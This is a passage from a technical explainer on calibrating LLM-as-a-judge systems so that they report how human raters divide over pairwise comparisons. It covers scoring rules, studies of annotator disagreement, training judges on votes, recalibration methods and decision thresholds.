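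The choice of distance matters more when there are few raters, because Manhattan and total variation distance can then reward exaggeration. Suppose 90% of people prefer B and five people rate the pair. All five will choose B 59% of the time. The average total variation distance from the observed share is 0.12 for a correct report of 0.9, but only 0.10 for a report of 1. With squared error, the correct report scores better, averaging 0.018 compared with 0.028. Baan and colleagues call their distance a proper scoring rule, which is nearly true with 100 raters but not with five.

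If the goal is only to measure a judge's average error, two raters per pair can be enough. Two randomly chosen people disagree about a pair with probability 2p\*(1 − p\*), which is twice the part of the expected Brier score that no judge can remove. This suggests a simple check:

1. Collect two independent votes on each of many pairs.
2. Calculate the judge's Brier score against the individual votes.
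3. Subtract half of the rate at which the two people disagree.

Subtracting half the rate at which two people disagree from the judge's Brier score gives an estimate of its average squared error against the true shares. For example, the judge that always reports 0.6 when the shares are 0.9 and 0.3 has a Brier score of 0.24. Two people disagree on 30% of pairs, so the judge's squared error is 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09. It is typically off by 0.30, even though its ECE is zero. The method needs many pairs to be precise, and it can't show which individual reports are wrong.

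### What 100 raters per item revealed

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, created ChaosNLI by collecting 464,500 labels on 4,645 existing items. To spot careless raters, they used items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier raters had agreed. They couldn't treat disagreement in general as a sign of carelessness, because it was what they wanted to measure. New raters had to pass a test on five of these items and then a training round. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and they blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%.

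The new majorities often contradicted the original labels:

| Part of ChaosNLI | Items | Original labels per item | Majority label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | 5 | 25.0% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 5 | 31.8% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 1 | 10.6% |

In one SNLI item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and raters judged whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the five original raters said yes, but 93 of the 100 new raters said that it neither follows nor is ruled out. On another item, about a person gliding with a parachute, the new raters split 50 to 50.

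The rates for SNLI and MNLI are high partly because Nie and colleagues chose only items on which three of the five original raters had agreed. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI set they drew from and 5.1% of the MNLI set. For αNLI, they relabelled the whole development set, but each original label came from one person. Raters were also told to pick the best category even when unsure, which may have created some of the disagreement.

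To find out how repeatable the splits were, Nie and colleagues asked a second group of 100 people about 200 items from each part. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two groups was 0.04 to 0.07. The best language models of 2020 were much further from the human split, at 0.21 on αNLI, 0.22 on SNLI and 0.31 on MNLI. On MNLI, giving all three labels the same probability scored 0.30, slightly better than every model. Predicting the majority label well didn't help much, since the most accurate model on SNLI and MNLI wasn't the closest to the human split on either.

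### Does reasoning help models predict disagreement?

More recent language models can estimate how people's judgments would split when asked directly. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using 60 set-ups and models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. They compared ordinary chat models with versions of DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The tasks were detecting hate speech, identifying emotions and, using HelpSteer2, predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers.

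Asking a model what share of people would choose an option worked much better for estimating that share than sampling ten answers and counting them. The average gap from the human share was smaller in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items and 98.3% on strongly divided ones. Sampling, however, was better at predicting the majority label. These results are good evidence for asking about preference shares directly, even though the answers were often inaccurate.

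These are the HelpSteer2 results when the models gave a share and saw no examples, averaged over the five model sizes. The second column gives the correlation between the predicted variance, p(1 − p), and the variance of the human votes. ModernBERT is a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human vote shares.

| Model | Correlation with human variance | Average gap, random items | Average gap, divided items |
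|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, no reasoning | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Chat model, brief reasoning | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 versions | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the task | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Across all tasks, brief reasoning made chat models more accurate on divided items in 70% of comparisons. The DeepSeek-R1 versions did better than chat models on these items in only 18% of comparisons, and making them reason for longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's response relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the instructions in the same way, while V3's response took account of people from different backgrounds.

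As a baseline, a judge that always reported 0.5 would be off by at most 0.17 on the divided items, because Ni and colleagues selected items on which the minority was between a third and a half of the raters. On average, the language models did worse than that. ModernBERT did better, but it may have predicted something close to 0.5 for every item, since its correlation with human variance was zero. Showing the language models five examples didn't help, and on HelpSteer2 it increased the average gap on random items in every comparison.

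### Do newer models do better?

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer but fairly small models on 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment with one or more of 28 categories. Each model answered 40 times per comment, at four levels of randomness, and the paper treated the frequencies of its answers as the model's distribution.

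| Model | Jensen–Shannon divergence from people | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The four language models' correlations are close to the 0.19 to 0.27 that Wang and colleagues found for GPT-4o on pairwise comparisons. Correcting the models' distributions with labelled data reduced their divergence from people's by 12% to 14% for three of the four, but they still diverged much more than RoBERTa's.

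These results probably make the models look worse than they are. They rely on sampled answers, which Ni and colleagues found less accurate than asking the model for a share, and three to five labels over 28 categories give a very rough picture of how people divide. RoBERTa's advantage doesn't come only from predicting disagreement better, because on comments where all raters agreed, its divergence was still 0.10, compared with 0.31 to 0.56 for the other models. Much of what it learned may be how these raters use the 28 categories.

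Lail tested gpt-5.6-terra on ChaosNLI and found that larger models also have difficulty. *Beyond Hard Labels* (November 2026) summarizes recent work as finding that language models' label distributions partly match human disagreement, though the match varies between models.

### What a competition between prediction methods found

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams predicted disagreement on four datasets. The organizers scored predictions on rating scales by Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far predictions are from people's answers along the scale. They used Manhattan distance for the other tasks. Lower scores are better on both measures. The baseline predicts the most common distribution in the training data for every item.

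| Task | Distance | Best team | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, yes or no | Manhattan | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | Manhattan, adapted | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Paraphrase, from −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 0.98 | 3.23 |

The organizers had used cross-entropy in earlier editions but dropped it after research showed that it can behave oddly as a distance. For example, a perfect report on a pair that splits people 70 to 30 has a cross-entropy of 0.61, while a poor report of 0.6 on a unanimous pair gets a better score, 0.51. (Cross-entropy still works for comparing judges on the same items, because the unavoidable part is then the same for all of them.)

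The irony dataset has only about five raters per item. If the true share were 0.7 on every item, even a perfect prediction would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.35 from the observed votes. The winning team's score may therefore have been closer to the best possible score than it looks in the table.

The three highest-ranked teams all predicted each rater's answer separately and then combined the predictions. Examples of a rater's earlier answers helped the overall winner a lot, while demographic information made almost no difference. But every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new people. A judge that reports preference shares usually has to make such predictions, because it has no ratings from most of the population it describes.

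### Which results apply to pairwise preferences?

Most of these tests involve other kinds of labels:

| Test | What people judged | People per item | Preferences between AI answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | Implication, or the likelier of two explanations | 100 | No |
| Ni and colleagues | Hate speech, emotions, chatbot answers | At least 4 | HelpSteer2 only |
| Inoshita and colleagues | Emotions | 3 to 5 | No |
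| LeWiDi-2025 | Sarcasm, irony, paraphrase, implication | Usually 4 to 6 | No |

A small test from October 2026, reported in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, did use pairwise preferences and had more encouraging results. Two researchers read descriptions of students and chose which of two answers each student would prefer. They made 204 comparisons without seeing the judge's output or each other's choices. They agreed with each other on 55% of the comparisons where the judge was least sure, and on 82% of those where it gave its highest probability.

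If two people each choose the judge's favourite with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 52% when q is 0.6 and 82% when q is 0.9. The observed agreement is very close to what the judge's probabilities imply. Agreement alone can't show whether the judge had the right favourite, but the judge chose the same answer as the two researchers in 119 of the 142 comparisons where they agreed. This evidence comes from only two people, who were guessing what someone else would like.

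αNLI has two options, like a pairwise preference, but it asks which explanation is more plausible, and knowledge of everyday events can help answer that. As Zhang and colleagues found, people often disagree about AI answers because they want different lengths, formats or levels of detail. A judge could be good at predicting one kind of disagreement and bad at the other. Even ratings of the same answers may not be a safe substitute for pairwise choices, since Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that the two capture related but distinct judgments.

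A good result on pairwise preferences may not carry over to a different group of people. Baan and colleagues warn that one set of votes may combine several subpopulations. For example, a judge that passes a test on an equal mix of specialists and beginners could still be badly wrong for a product that only beginners use.

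## Can a judge be trained to report how people divide?

In some of the tests above, small models trained on human votes predicted disagreement better than much larger models without that training. An LLM judge could be trained on votes too, but most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, and you can't tell from one vote how a hundred people would divide.

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues compared two ways to spend a budget of 50,000 votes:

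- Collect ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs, then use supervised training to teach the judge to write the observed share, such as 0.7.
- Collect one vote on each of 50,000 pairs, then use reinforcement learning to reward the judge when its written probability is close to the vote.

They tried both on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the single votes produced the better judges.

### How single votes can teach a share

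During reinforcement learning, the judge writes 32 replies to each pair, each with a probability p that B is better. The software scores the replies, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. Let y be 1 if the voter chose B and 0 if the voter chose A. Li and colleagues tested two rewards:

$$R_{\text{Brier}} = 1-(p-y)^2$$

$$R_{\log} = y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

For the logarithmic reward, they keep p between 0.001 and 0.999, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. A reply without a readable number gets the lowest possible reward. If 70% of people prefer B, these are the average rewards for four reports:

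| Report | Brier reward | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | −2.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.69 |

Both rewards are highest when the judge reports the true share. A simpler reward, one point for naming the voter's choice, would train the judge to give verdicts. If 70% of voters choose B, naming B every time would earn 0.70 on average, while naming B 70% of the time would earn 0.58.

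The Brier reward works because a surprising vote moves the report further than an expected one. If 70% of votes are for B and the judge reports 0.7, each vote for B pushes the report up with a force of 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6, and each vote for A pushes it down with a force of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Weighted by how often each vote occurs, both pushes average 0.42, so the report stays where it is. At a report of 0.9, the downward push is stronger on average, so the report falls.

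The original version of GRPO, the algorithm that Li and colleagues used, breaks this balance. It divides each reply's advantage over the average by the spread of the rewards for that pair. A vote for A then moves the report about as much as a vote for B, so the larger number of votes for B pushes the report towards 1. A developer who wants the judge to report vote shares should leave that division out.

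The judge has to learn what share of people prefer an answer from groups of similar pairs, because its training data doesn't give the share for any particular pair. If 1,000 training pairs each set a short answer against a detailed one, and voters chose the detailed one in 700 of them, the best single report for such pairs is 0.7. Li and colleagues prove that the best possible judge reports the true share for every pair, assuming the model can represent all those shares. If the true share is 90% for half of these pairs and 50% for the other half, a model that can't distinguish the two kinds will report 0.7 for both, which is calibrated across the group but wrong for each pair.

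Supervised training on single votes would fail to teach a judge to write probabilities, because the only numbers to copy would be 0 and 1. It would work if the developer instead read the probabilities the judge assigns to the tokens "A" and "B", since the usual training loss for one token is the logarithmic score. Li and colleagues preferred a written number because the judge can then also explain its reasoning.

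### What the training achieved

Li and colleagues tested the judges on 1,000 new pairs with ten votes each. They measured the squared error of the judges' reports against the share of votes, and measured agreement and expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority label.

| Method | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: agreement | Gemma: ECE | Qwen: squared error | Qwen: agreement | Qwen: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
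| Written probability | 0.126 | 78% | 0.118 | 0.182 | 67% | 0.185 |
| Written probability after reasoning | 0.107 | 79% | 0.087 | 0.157 | 72% | 0.169 |
| Vote share over 30 runs | 0.122 | 79% | 0.137 | 0.184 | 73% | 0.208 |
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 81% | 0.129 | 0.178 | 74% | 0.210 |
| Token probabilities, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 81% | 0.083 | 0.117 | 74% | 0.153 |
| Supervised training | 0.097 | 83% | 0.097 | 0.114 | 83% | 0.134 |
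| Supervised training with reasoning | 0.103 | 82% | 0.111 | 0.103 | 81% | 0.110 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier | 0.076 | 87% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 86% | 0.102 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic | 0.093 | 85% | 0.114 | 0.119 | 82% | 0.147 |

Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward had the lowest squared error and the highest agreement for both models. But temperature scaling, which fits one constant and leaves the model unchanged, came close for Gemma. It beat three of the four trained versions on squared error and all four on ECE, though the gap between 0.083 and 0.088 is too small to mean much on 1,000 pairs. Training had a clearer advantage for Qwen.

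The paper's largest headline reduction in squared error, 51%, compares the best trained Qwen with the probabilities untrained Qwen wrote in its answers. Compared with temperature scaling, the best training reduced squared error by 24% for Qwen and only 9% for Gemma. Temperature scaling alone achieved 68% of the best trained judge's improvement over raw token probabilities for Qwen and 81% for Gemma. Some of the remaining error comes from estimating each share from ten votes, which adds at most 0.025 to the squared error.

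Training had a bigger advantage in picking the majority's choice. It raised agreement from 81% to 87% for Gemma and from 74% to 86% for Qwen. Temperature scaling can't reverse a verdict, so it leaves agreement unchanged. Li and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which measures a judge's leaning towards A or B on an empty question and subtracts it. This raised Qwen's agreement to 76% but lowered Gemma's to 78%.

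The two training methods differ in both algorithm and data. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. The resulting Qwen judge was better than the untrained one but worse than the one trained on 50,000 single votes. This suggests that a greater variety of pairs helps training more than precise labels do. Supervised training may also be at a disadvantage because it treats the number as text, so it penalizes 0.6 and 0.1 equally when the target is 0.7.

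The logarithmic reward did worse than the Brier reward, perhaps because it penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. If a judge reports a 0.99 probability that the voter prefers B and the voter chooses A, the reward is −4.6, compared with −1.2 for a report of 0.7. Li and colleagues suggest that these penalties made training unstable.

### Whose preferences did the judges learn?

The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing personas rather than from people, so the results measure how well small models learned to predict Gemini's votes. Some of the rise in agreement may come from learning a stronger judge's preferences. The personas are also similar, since all seven prompts ask for helpfulness and accuracy, and most then add one emphasis, such as tone or brevity. People may divide more often than these personas do, or over different pairs.

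Li and colleagues also tested their judges on PandaLM, a set of 1,000 samples on which three human experts voted, and on JudgeBench, where every pair has a correct answer. On JudgeBench, a judge evaluates each pair in both orders and gets no credit when its two verdicts conflict, so accuracy can fall below 50%.

| Judge | PandaLM, agreement | PandaLM, F1 | JudgeBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
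| Gemma, reinforcement learning with Brier reward | 73.2% | 0.62 | 46.6% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning with Brier reward | 73.0% | 0.56 | 44.9% |
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | 0.62 | Not listed |
| GPT-4o | Not listed | Not listed | 50.9% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 65.1% | 0.62 | 25.1% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Not listed | Not listed | 53.4% |

The trained judges agreed with the human majority more often than GPT-4 did. Their F1 scores, which give equal weight to A, B and ties, were no better, probably because they rarely called ties. On JudgeBench they were roughly level with Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 44.6%. (All these judges are now old, and GPT-6 Astra, as mentioned earlier, does far better.)

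Neither comparison includes untrained Gemma or Qwen, so the results can't show how much the training helped with human votes, or support the paper's claim that training preserved accuracy on objective tasks. The PandaLM test measured only agreement with the majority, although three votes per pair would have been enough to estimate the average error in the predicted shares, using the correction for rater disagreement from the previous section.

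A third test on human data did measure how people divided, but only across all comparisons combined. People preferred Gemma 1.0 to Gemma 1.1 in 43% of 900 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Untrained Qwen predicted 74% or 60%, depending on whether it reasoned first, while the four trained versions predicted between 31% and 37%. Training made the predictions much more accurate, but all four trained judges overestimated how often people preferred the newer model, Gemma 1.1.

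### Training on human votes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained judges on human labels directly. The NeurIPS version of the paper has the title *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). Their method adjusts the probabilities of the answer tokens to match the observed shares, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the judge's probabilities are q₁, q₂ and so on, the divergence is

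$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the human split and the judge's reported probabilities is zero when the two match and very large when the judge gives almost no probability to an option that some people chose. If people split 70–30, a judge that reports 0.9 for the majority option has a divergence of 0.15, and one that reports 0.999 has a divergence of 1.46. Minimizing the divergence is the same as minimizing the average logarithmic loss over individual votes.

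Chen and colleagues then make two changes. To stabilize training, the first gives 80% of the weight to the KL divergence and 20% to ordinary cross-entropy against the majority label. However, when the majority prefers B, this moves the best report from the share p to 0.8p + 0.2. For a share of 0.7, the best report becomes 0.76.

The other change, the adversarial step, works in the opposite direction. Five human votes give only a rough estimate of the share, so Chen and colleagues train against a range of possible shares:

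1. Start from the observed distribution of votes.
2. Search nearby distributions for one that fits the judge's current report worse, taking five small steps and staying within a distance of 0.25.
3. Update the judge to reduce its loss on that distribution.

With two options, the search could move an observed share of 0.7 anywhere from 0.52 to 0.88. If everyone chose B, it could lower B's share from 1 to 0.82. Ignoring the cross-entropy term, the report with the smallest worst-case loss would then be about 0.93 instead of 1, which is sensibly cautious after five unanimous votes.

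They tested the method on two sets of sentence pairs labelled for implication (SNLI and MNLI), on summary ratings from 1 to 5 (SummEval), and on preferences between chatbot answers (MT-Bench). The table gives the KL divergence from the human labels, so lower is better.

| Judge | SNLI | MNLI | SummEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 1.75 | 1.16 | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 2.08 | 1.77 | 4.94 | 3.36 |
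| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on majority labels | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on shares | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.90 | 0.67 | 3.60 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on majority labels | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on shares | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Training on shares instead of majority labels cut the divergence by more than half on SNLI and MNLI. Accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points and rose by as much as 2.2 points across the eight comparisons.

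The improvement looks large partly because the untrained judges did so badly. Giving every label equal probability results in a divergence of at most 1.10 with three labels and 1.61 with five. Untrained GPT-4o and Qwen exceeded those limits on all four datasets because they gave near-zero probabilities to labels that people chose. Recalibrating them with a single fitted constant would have fixed much of this, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare their method with recalibration.

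MT-Bench is the dataset that most closely tests how people divide over two AI answers, and almost all of the gain on it came from the adversarial step. Qwen's divergence was 0.833 with majority labels, 0.831 with shares alone, and 0.675 with shares and the adversarial step. MT-Bench guarantees only one vote per comparison, and a single vote makes the share and the majority label identical. So the judge seems to have improved by becoming less confident in general rather than by learning which pairs divide people.

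### Recalibration without retraining

Temperature scaling divides the judge's log-odds by a constant T, whose fitted value depends on the labels used. Suppose a judge reports 0.99 for B on a group of pairs where, on average, 80% of people choose B, and B has the majority on 95% of the pairs. Fitting to individual votes gives T = 3.3 and a corrected report of 0.80. Fitting to majority labels gives T = 1.6 and a report of 0.95, which is the probability that most people prefer B rather than the share who do. As with reinforcement learning, one vote per pair is enough to fit T if the votes come from randomly drawn people.

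In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured this difference for three small language models on ChaosNLI. The constants fitted to the human split were 2.2 to 3.5 times as large as those fitted to single labels. For BERT-base on the MNLI items, using the larger constant cut the squared error, summed over the labels, from 0.284 to 0.165. A more flexible correction, isotonic regression, left similar gaps between the two kinds of labels.

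However, part of this gap probably arises because Dogah fitted one constant on ordinary held-out items and the other on ChaosNLI items, which are unusually contentious. On the MNLI items, the constant fitted to the human split also had a lower ECE against majority labels, 0.054 compared with 0.204, which wouldn't happen if only the type of label mattered. A developer should therefore fit the constant on pairs like those the judge will see.

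Other corrections use more than one constant. *Dirichlet calibration* multiplies the logarithms of the judge's probabilities by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted constant for each label, so it can correct a judge that hardly ever gives a 5. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) fits a linear map from the judge's labels to human ones. In its basic form, this amounts to looking up how people usually rated items that the judge gave the same label. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses a statistical model to recalibrate a judge's scores from a small set of human labels, and the model works with judges available only through an API. *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026) predicts human scores from the judge's score and its written rationale.

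*Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-judges to Human Judgment Distribution* (Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that corrects confident and uncertain judgments differently. It sorts items into three groups by how spread out the judge's distribution is, and trains a small neural network for each group to predict the share of people who gave each judgment. The original version uses the probabilities a judge writes in its reply, so it needs no access to the model's internals.

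### Changing the judge's internal state

If the judge reports 0.9 on two pairs, corrections that use only its probabilities give both pairs the same corrected probability, even if people divide on one and not the other. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) tried to overcome this limit in *Human-Residual Steering* by using information inside the model.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Human-Residual Steering (HRS) changes the hidden state h at one layer and lets the remaining layers run as usual:

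$$h' = h+\alpha\,V a(x)$$

V usually has eight columns, each a direction in which the hidden state can move, and a(x) gives the distance to move in each direction for item x. A linear formula computes a(x) from the original hidden state and the judge's original scores for the possible ratings. The constant α sets the overall strength of the movement.

Training adjusts V and the formula, but not the judge's own weights, using individual human ratings and a proper scoring rule. For ordered ratings, this rule is the ranked probability score, which adds up the squared errors in the cumulative probabilities, so when someone gave a 5, predicting 4 gets a smaller penalty than predicting 1. With only two options, it is the Brier score.

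Before training HRS, Lyu and colleagues checked whether a change at a single layer could work. They calculated a correction for each test item from its human ratings. This cut the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the judge's distribution and the human one from 0.565 to 0.179. In practice, a judge has to predict the correction without seeing the ratings, which is much harder.

### How much of the gain comes from recalibration?

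Lyu and colleagues compared HRS with simpler corrections on 14 sets of human ratings from eight datasets, using Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. They also re-implemented Chen and colleagues' training. In the one pairwise set, three people compared two pieces of code on a six-point scale. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance from the human ratings, computed with natural logarithms, so the maximum is 0.83.

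| Method | Average over 14 sets | Pairwise code preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 | 0.608 |
| Steindl and colleagues' method | 0.449 | 0.600 |
| Steindl and colleagues' method, log-probabilities as input | 0.396 | 0.582 |
| Linear map from the judge's verdict | 0.393 | 0.601 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.576 |
| HRS | 0.352 | 0.546 |
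| Chen and colleagues' training | 0.338 | 0.519 |

HRS beat every correction of the judge's output on 13 of the 14 sets, but Dirichlet calibration, one of these corrections, achieved 88% of HRS's average gain and 83% of the gain from full training. For the other three judges that Lyu and colleagues tested, choosing the best simple correction for each set achieved 84% to 92% of HRS's gain.

The linear map uses only the judge's single most likely rating, yet it achieved 76% of the gain from full training, compared with 39% for temperature scaling, which uses the whole distribution. In these tests, knowing how people usually respond after each verdict helped more than crudely correcting the judge's probabilities.

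This is partly because some of the human ratings are very lopsided. In SummEval, about 85% of expert ratings for consistency are 5. A correction can do well there just by learning that people usually give a 5. On that set, the linear map cut the distance from 0.772 to 0.214, while temperature scaling, which can't change the most likely rating, cut it only to 0.622.

Pairwise preferences offer no such shortcut if the order of the responses is random. On the code preferences, Dirichlet calibration achieved 53% of the gain from full training and the linear map only 33%. The untrained judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with people's preferences. HRS raised this to 0.51 and full training to 0.63. Recalibration works well when a judge ranks pairs correctly but is overconfident. When a judge ranks them badly, training adds much more, as it did for Qwen in Li and colleagues' experiment.

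The remaining distances are partly due to noise in the human ratings. For a two-option item with a true share of 0.7 and three raters, even a perfect report would differ from the raters' split by about 0.19 on average. The comparison may also be unfair to Steindl and colleagues' method, because Lyu and colleagues had no code for it and used token probabilities instead of written ones.

More accurate distributions can also reduce the number of human ratings needed for a precise estimate. Lyu and colleagues estimated an overall average for the code preferences and for the helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer2, combining HRS's predictions with human ratings for 10% of the items. The estimates were as precise as those from 38% to 39% more human ratings without any predictions. The untrained judge's predictions added little precision or reduced it.

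HRS trains at most about 115,000 parameters, compared with 10.1 million for Chen and colleagues' method, but it saves less time than that difference suggests. On HelpSteer2, the whole procedure took about 189 minutes, compared with 210 to 240 for full training. HRS also needs access to the model's hidden states, so it can't be used with judges available only through an API. None of these experiments trained a judge with more than 14 billion parameters, so the gains for current frontier judges are unknown.

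Simple corrections are hard to beat when there are few labels. On all three datasets that Lyu and colleagues tested, Dirichlet calibration did nearly as well with 100 training items as with the full training data. On one of them, a sentiment task, it did slightly better than both HRS and full training at 100 items, but worse than both at 1,000.

Simple corrections also worked better on a new task. Lyu and colleagues fitted each method on one set of ratings and applied it to another, using seven sets with five-point scales. The average ranked probability score, where lower is better, was 1.10 for the untrained judge, 0.85 for HRS, 0.79 for full training and 0.73 for Dirichlet calibration. All three methods scored between 0.45 and 0.49 when fitted on the task they were tested on, so human votes on the task itself make a large difference whichever method a developer chooses.

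## When does a probability lead to a better decision?

Suppose a support chatbot gives answer A to a common question, and its developer is thinking of replacing it with answer B. If B is better, the switch gains G. If A is better, the switch costs L. Keeping A gains and costs nothing. When the probability that B is better is p, the expected value of switching is

$$pG-(1-p)L$$

which is positive when

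$$p>\frac{L}{L+G}$$

This is a simple case of the general rule in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which is to use the probabilities to calculate the expected cost of each option and then choose the option with the lowest.

If a wrong switch costs 4 and a right one gains 1, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. Here is what happens on three questions:

| Probability that B is better | Expected value of switching | Following the verdict | Using the 0.8 threshold |
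|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −1.25 | Switch | Keep A |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | Switch | Keep A |
| 0.90 | +0.50 | Switch | Switch |
| Total | | −1.00 | +0.50 |

The verdict is B every time, and B is always the likelier winner. But a developer who ignored the judge and always kept A would end up with 0, which is better than the result of following the verdicts.

### When a verdict is enough

If L and G are equal, the threshold is 0.5, which a verdict already uses. A verdict also works when L and G differ if the judge applies the right threshold, for instance because its instructions tell it to name B only when B is at least 80% likely to be better. Verdicts can fail when several people use the same ones, or when one person's L or G changes. The table shows the total expected value on the three questions for users who all gain 1 from a right switch but lose different amounts from a wrong one.

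| Cost of a wrong switch | Right threshold | Ordinary verdicts | Verdicts with 0.8 built in | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each kind of verdict is best for one of these users, while the probabilities work for all three. This advantage comes only from items whose probabilities fall between the users' thresholds. If every probability were above 0.95 or below 0.05, all three users would make the same decisions and ordinary verdicts would be enough.

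Writing the threshold into the instructions also relies on the judge to apply it correctly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gave language models evidence and the costs of both kinds of error, then asked for a probability and a choice between acting and holding back. Models without special training failed even in this simple setting, either because their stated probability shifted once they had a decision to make or because they misapplied the costs. It is safer for the judge to report a probability and for ordinary software to compare it with the threshold.

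### Errors in the probability move the threshold

An overconfident judge makes a developer switch too easily. Suppose one judge doubles the true log-odds and another halves them:

| True probability | Overconfident judge reports | Underconfident judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

A developer who applies the 0.8 threshold to the overconfident judge's reports switches for two questions and ends up with 0.25 instead of 0.50, because this judge reports 0.8 when the true probability is 0.67. The underconfident judge reports 0.8 only when the true probability is 0.94, so the developer never switches and ends up with 0. Both judges give the same verdicts as a perfect one, so a user who considers both kinds of error equally bad wouldn't notice anything wrong. Recalibration, as described in the previous section, would correct both judges'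 probabilities.

Tests of the decision model Jev show why developers should check calibration on their own data. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found an expected calibration error of 0.019 for Jev 1.14 across several pairwise benchmarks, compared with 0.038 to 0.087 for four generative judges. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) cites two studies of the earlier Jev 1.13 with conflicting results. One found it well calibrated on 37 datasets. The other found it so underconfident on a synthetic benchmark that, when some errors matter more than others, using its probabilities could lead to worse decisions than using its top answer.

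The average error can also be low even when the error near the threshold is large. If only 5% of items get a report near 0.8, and those reports are all 0.2 too high, they add only 0.01 to the expected calibration error. Conversely, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a user with one fixed threshold needs accurate calibration only at that threshold. Elsewhere, the report only has to fall on the correct side of it. Calibration over the whole range matters for users who may want to move the threshold later.

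### A share of people is not a probability of harm

The formula also works when p is the share of users who prefer B. If that share is 90%, and each satisfied user counts as +1 and each dissatisfied user as −4, the average value of switching to B is 0.5 per user. But this average includes only the effects of giving people an answer they like or dislike.

Suppose B is popular because it is shorter, but it is shorter because it omits a warning about a rare drug interaction. If the omission seriously injures one user in 1,000, and each injury counts as a loss of 1,000 on the same scale, the average value falls by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5. The injured user may well have preferred B. The preference share doesn't measure this risk, so the developer needs to estimate it separately. Doctors face the same problem. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language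 Models* (2026) notes that a low probability of disease can count as high risk when missing the disease would be very harmful.

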